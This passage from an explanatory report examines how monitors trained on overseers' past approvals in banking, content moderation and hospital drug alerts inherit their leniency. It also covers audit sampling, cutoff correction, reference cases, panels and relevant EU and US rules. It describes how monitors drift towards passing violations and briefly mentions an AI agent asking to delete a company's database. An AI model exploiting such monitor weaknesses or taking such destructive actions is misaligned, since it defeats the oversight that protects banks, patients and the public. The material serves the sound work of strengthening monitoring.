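| Estimated violations approved | 2,050 | 950 | 3,000 |
| Correctly rejected | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Catch rate | 1% | 34% | 14% |

Each audited next-day transfer represents 10 approved ones, and each other audited transfer represents 190. The estimated total is the same as before, but the analysts turn out to miss nearly every violation among the next-day transfers. The 34 percent is imprecise because it rests on only five violations. The true figure could be from about 18 to 61 percent, but even the low end is far above 1 percent. A simple random sample of 1,000 would have included only about 50 next-day transfers.

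This works only for types that someone thinks to separate. The bank should therefore draw part of every audit at random from all approved items, then look for features the violations share.

### Moving the cutoff

The audit gives a developer the tolerance rate needed to correct the cutoff for noisy labels. With a tolerance rate of 86 percent and no false alarms, the cutoff drops from 0.5 to 0.07. If leniency is uniform, this may be all the bank needs. In the table's case, however, the monitor would still pass every next-day transfer, because their scores can't exceed 0.01, and it would flag other transfers with as little as a 21 percent chance of being violations.

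Separate cutoffs of about 0.17 and 0.005 would solve the problem in theory. But the log contains only 20 rejected next-day transfers among 5,020, and a real model is unlikely to learn from 20 examples which of the other 5,000 are suspicious. With a corrected cutoff, a monitor can flag violations that overseers sometimes catch, but it needs other labels to flag those they almost never catch.

A developer can also choose a cutoff by cost. Tax and colleagues describe empirical thresholding, which looks for the cutoff with the lowest total cost on labeled data. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, but the labels have to be right, so an audit sample works better than the log. The developer also has to assign a cost to each kind of mistake, and some costs, such as damage to a company's reputation, are hard to estimate.

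### Relabeling a sample

The bank can also use the auditors' verdicts as training labels, which works much better if it also removes the old labels it no longer trusts. The audit by type found 205 violations among next-day transfers, ten times as many as the log contained, but the log still labels the 4,500 unaudited next-day transfers as acceptable. If the bank corrects only the audited transfers, the average score for this type rises from 0.4 to 4.5 percent. If it drops the 4,500 and counts each audited transfer ten times, the average rises to 41 percent, which is the estimated share of violations.

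Auditors' time is expensive, so developers often use a model to select which items people should label, a method called active learning. It typically selects the items whose predictions are least certain or whose labels are expected to improve the model most. This is a poor way to find tolerance, because a monitor trained on thousands of consistent closures gives such items a high probability of being acceptable. Sending back only the items that the model and the overseers labeled differently, as Shekhar and colleagues did with newspaper comments, has the same weakness. A random sample is less efficient but includes violations that both the model and the overseers pass.

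### Looking below the cutoff

Banks commonly check their alert thresholds through below-the-line testing, in which they review some transactions that fell just short of raising an alert. For example, a bank with a cutoff of 0.30 might review 200 transfers that scored between 0.20 and 0.30. If many deserve escalation, it lowers the cutoff. This takes little work and can reveal a cutoff that is slightly too high, but it would miss the import firm's transfers, which scored about 0.03. Also, if the usual analysts do the review, they may close the same kinds of cases again.

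Reviewing a random share of everything the monitor passes also covers items with low scores, and can stop repeated retraining from driving the catch rate towards zero. The main drawback is the labor. At a rate of 1 percent, a monitor that passes 100,000 items a month needs 1,000 reviews. The results are also noisy, since a single violation found among the table's other transfers counts as 190 violations. Tax and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which removing bias from the data almost always makes a model's predictions more variable.

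To find out whether its monitor blocks too much, a merchant has to let through some payments that it would otherwise block and see whether they prove fraudulent. Random review of passed items can't show this. Tax and colleagues suggest reducing the losses with methods designed for multi-armed bandits, problems in which a decision-maker has to balance learning against immediate reward. The merchant would favor payments with a low expected loss or an uncertain score, rather than approving payments purely at random. It must record each payment's chance of approval so that it can weight the results correctly. The method is unsuitable where one mistake could be disastrous, such as when an AI agent asks to delete a company's database.

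### Outcomes and recorded facts

Outcome labels can correct tolerance if violations cause harm that someone notices and reports. They can also measure how tolerant the reviewers were. If investigators examined 200 fraudulent payments that cardholders later disputed, and cleared 60 of them, their tolerance rate for that kind of fraud was about 30 percent. Card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, so the bank knows how long to wait before calculating the rate.

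However, outcomes don't measure compliance with a rule. A dangerous command may happen to destroy nothing, and a patient may tolerate a risky combination of drugs. If a developer labels those cases acceptable because they ended well, the monitor learns to accept risks that happened not to cause harm, as NASA accepted O-ring damage after shuttles returned safely. Outcome labels are therefore safer to use as evidence that an approval was wrong than that it was right.

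A company without useful outcome data can at least record the facts of each case separately from the verdict. A bank's log might list how many people paid into the account, how soon the money left, and whether the firm explained the transfer, followed by the analyst's decision. If the bank finds that analysts closed 240 of 300 files with the same worrying facts, it knows which practice to examine. It can also relabel old cases when the rule changes, without reopening the files.

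People who know the rule may report fewer incriminating facts, as participants did in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, so someone who isn't deciding the case should record the facts. The experiment also shows that a literal reading of a rule can be much stricter than almost anyone's considered judgment, so developers shouldn't turn the facts into labels automatically.

### Weighting recent decisions

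If overseers have become stricter, a developer can give more weight to their recent decisions, for example by halving the weight of a decision with each year of age. For the moderators in the earlier example, who caught 40, 60 and 80 percent of violations in three successive years, weights of ¼, ½ and 1 raise the catch rate in the labels from 60 to 69 percent.

If the moderators had instead become more lenient, and the three rates were 80, 60 and 40 percent, the same weights would lower the catch rate in the labels from 60 to 51 percent. A developer who sees only that rejections rose or fell can't tell whether moderators became stricter or more lenient, because the number of violations may have changed. An audit of a few hundred approved items from each year would help. Giving recent decisions more weight can also speed up a feedback loop.

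### Panels for disputed cases

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sends difficult cases on Reddit to several moderators instead of one. It cites two earlier studies in which pairs of moderators disagreed about 13 and 23 percent of comments. A panel for every comment would take too much time, so the system uses a model trained on moderation logs to predict how each moderator on the team would decide, and recommends a panel when it predicts disagreement. In one version of the design, the case stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and moderators can't see other votes until they have cast their own.

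In a simulation on a large set of comments rated for toxicity, Venire sent a third of cases to a panel and achieved nearly the same consistency as sending every case to a panel. The researchers also paid crowd workers to apply a real rule from the subreddit r/ChangeMyView. On that smaller set, Venire had to send 60 percent of cases to a panel for a similar result. In both tests, it did better than choosing cases at random.

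Panels correct inconsistency, which is different from tolerance. If every moderator would approve a certain kind of abuse, the model predicts agreement and recommends no panel, a limit that also applies to treating expert consistency as evidence of correctness. A majority vote can even increase tolerance. Suppose three overseers judge independently and each catches a violation with probability *q*. The chance that at least two catch it is

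*q*²(3 − 2*q*).

If *q* is 0.8, the panel catches 90 percent of violations, but if *q* is 0.14, as in the audit example, it catches only 5 percent. Letting a single vote escalate a case raises the 5 percent to 36 percent, but it also raises the false alarm rate to about 9 percent if each overseer wrongly rejects 3 percent of acceptable items. Panels are therefore most useful for violations that a majority of overseers already recognize.

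### Reference cases

Auditors' standards can change too. To detect this, a company can keep a fixed set of reference cases, with verdicts that several people agreed on after carefully comparing each case with the written standard. It can run every new version of the monitor on these cases and occasionally slip some into the auditors' normal work. The set should include acceptable cases as well as violations, because otherwise a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

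| Catch rate on reference cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Monitor's falls, auditors' is steady | The monitor has become more lenient |
| Monitor's is steady, auditors' falls | Regular audits now underestimate tolerance |
| Both fall | The monitor may have learned from increasingly lenient auditors |
| Both are steady, but regular audits find more missed violations | New kinds of violation have probably appeared |

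Testing each version of a monitor on the same cases makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose one version catches 80 of 100 reference violations and the next catches 70. If the new version misses 12 that the old one caught and catches 2 that the old one missed, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1.3 percent of the time.

The developer must keep the reference cases out of the training data and must not use scores on them to choose between models, or the monitor will improve on those cases alone. Auditors may also begin to recognize repeated cases. Any fixed set becomes outdated as people find new ways to break the rules. The company can add cases each year, but should report results for the original set separately so that the versions remain comparable.

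### When practice may be better than the rule

All these corrections treat departures from the written standard as mistakes, but overseers may have good reasons to depart from it. The people who write a rule can't foresee every case, and overseers see the results of applying it. Doctors who ignored the allergy alerts in Poly and colleagues' review were usually right to do so. A monitor that enforced every such rule literally would waste people's time and could lead them to ignore the warnings that matter.

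Written standards can also stay in force for decades. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates US national banks, withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. Sometimes practice comes before the rule. Koshy and colleagues cite interviews in which moderators of online communities described writing and revising their guidelines, often in response to particular incidents. One moderator had been told only to do whatever seemed to make the community better. In a community like that, past decisions may be the best available statement of the standard.

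This argument's weakness is that a decision log doesn't record whether an approval was a considered exception or a habit. Leniency may also benefit some people and harm others. An analyst who closes a money-laundering alert has a shorter queue, while the victims of the crime never learn of the decision. A monitor that has learned the exception applies it to every similar case, and nobody has to justify it again.

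A company can resolve this by requiring someone to write the exception down before the monitor learns it. When an audit finds that overseers regularly depart from the rule, the exception goes to a person who has authority over the rule and whose own workload doesn't depend on the decision. Many hospitals might accept "Do not warn about a drug that the patient has taken safely since the allergy was recorded", with limits for certain drugs, but few banks would accept "close alerts on small firms that send their money abroad the next day". If the company adopts the exception, it changes the written standard and labels the cases as acceptable; if it rejects the exception, it labels them as violations. While it is undecided, it can leave the cases out of training and send new ones to a person.

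An exception needs a measurable limit, an expiry date and a count of how often people use it, because writing it down doesn't make it safe. NASA issued formal waivers for its O-rings, and they did not prevent the Challenger accident. If NASA's acceptance of O-ring erosion had lapsed automatically the first time the damage exceeded the calculated maximum, managers would have had to justify the next launch without relying on that acceptance.

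Some organizations can't make this choice alone. A newspaper can relax its own rules on comments, but a bank can't exempt itself from a legal duty to report suspicious activity. It can only ask lawmakers or regulators to change the rule, and an audit showing that the rule produces mostly useless reports would be good evidence for the change.

Koshy and colleagues also describe jury learning, in which a model predicts how each annotator would label an item and lets its operator choose whose judgments count. A hospital could use something similar to compare a monitor that follows its pharmacists with one that follows its residents. This would make the choice of standard visible, though it would not show which group is right.

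### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, sets rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must remove, or at least minimize, the risk that outputs which may be biased will shape the system's later inputs, and must address any remaining feedback loops with suitable measures. The article doesn't specify whether a system that its developer retrains every few months counts as continuing to learn. Because the provision is aimed at feedback loops, it wouldn't obviously cover tolerance that a monitor inherited from decisions made before it existed. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's robustness rules more generally.

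As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason was that the technical standards developers can follow to show compliance were late. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared.

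These rules won't cover many of the monitors most exposed to inherited tolerance. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a system whose main purpose is to detect fraud doesn't count as high-risk. Anti-money-laundering systems ordinarily don't either, unless they also assess a person's creditworthiness.

On April 17, 2026, US bank supervisors changed their guidance on models. The previous framework had governed banks' practice since 2011, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes good practice but sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe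 practices or breaks the law.

Two of its principles bear on inherited tolerance. One is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. An audit by people outside the alert team would fit this description. The other is outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares a model's output with what actually happened. The agencies add that when a model relies heavily on expert judgment, this analysis helps evaluate that judgment. For money laundering, however, the nearest thing to an outcome is usually an investigator's decision, so the comparison would not reveal tolerance that the monitor and the investigators share.

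The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it covers a classifier trained on analysts' decisions but not a language model that reads their past cases. On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework for its bank examiners, which uses the term "super intelligence" for AI in general but mainly addresses generative AI and agents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that banks consider the quality of data created through logs and feedback, and that they monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Both suggestions are relevant to approvals that become training data, but the framework imposes no requirements on banks.

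The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers plan updates in advance. Its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025. Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, which covers an earlier version, that a plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once the FDA has authorized the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan may still need one. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance isn't legally enforceable.

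If a filter for drug alerts counts as a medical device, which not all clinical software does, its manufacturer could use such a plan to limit drift. The plan could require each retrained version to catch at least as many violations in a fixed set of reference cases as the version the FDA first authorized. Comparing each version only with the one before would be weaker, because a manufacturer that allowed a loss of up to two percentage points per update could lose 20 points over ten updates while passing every test.
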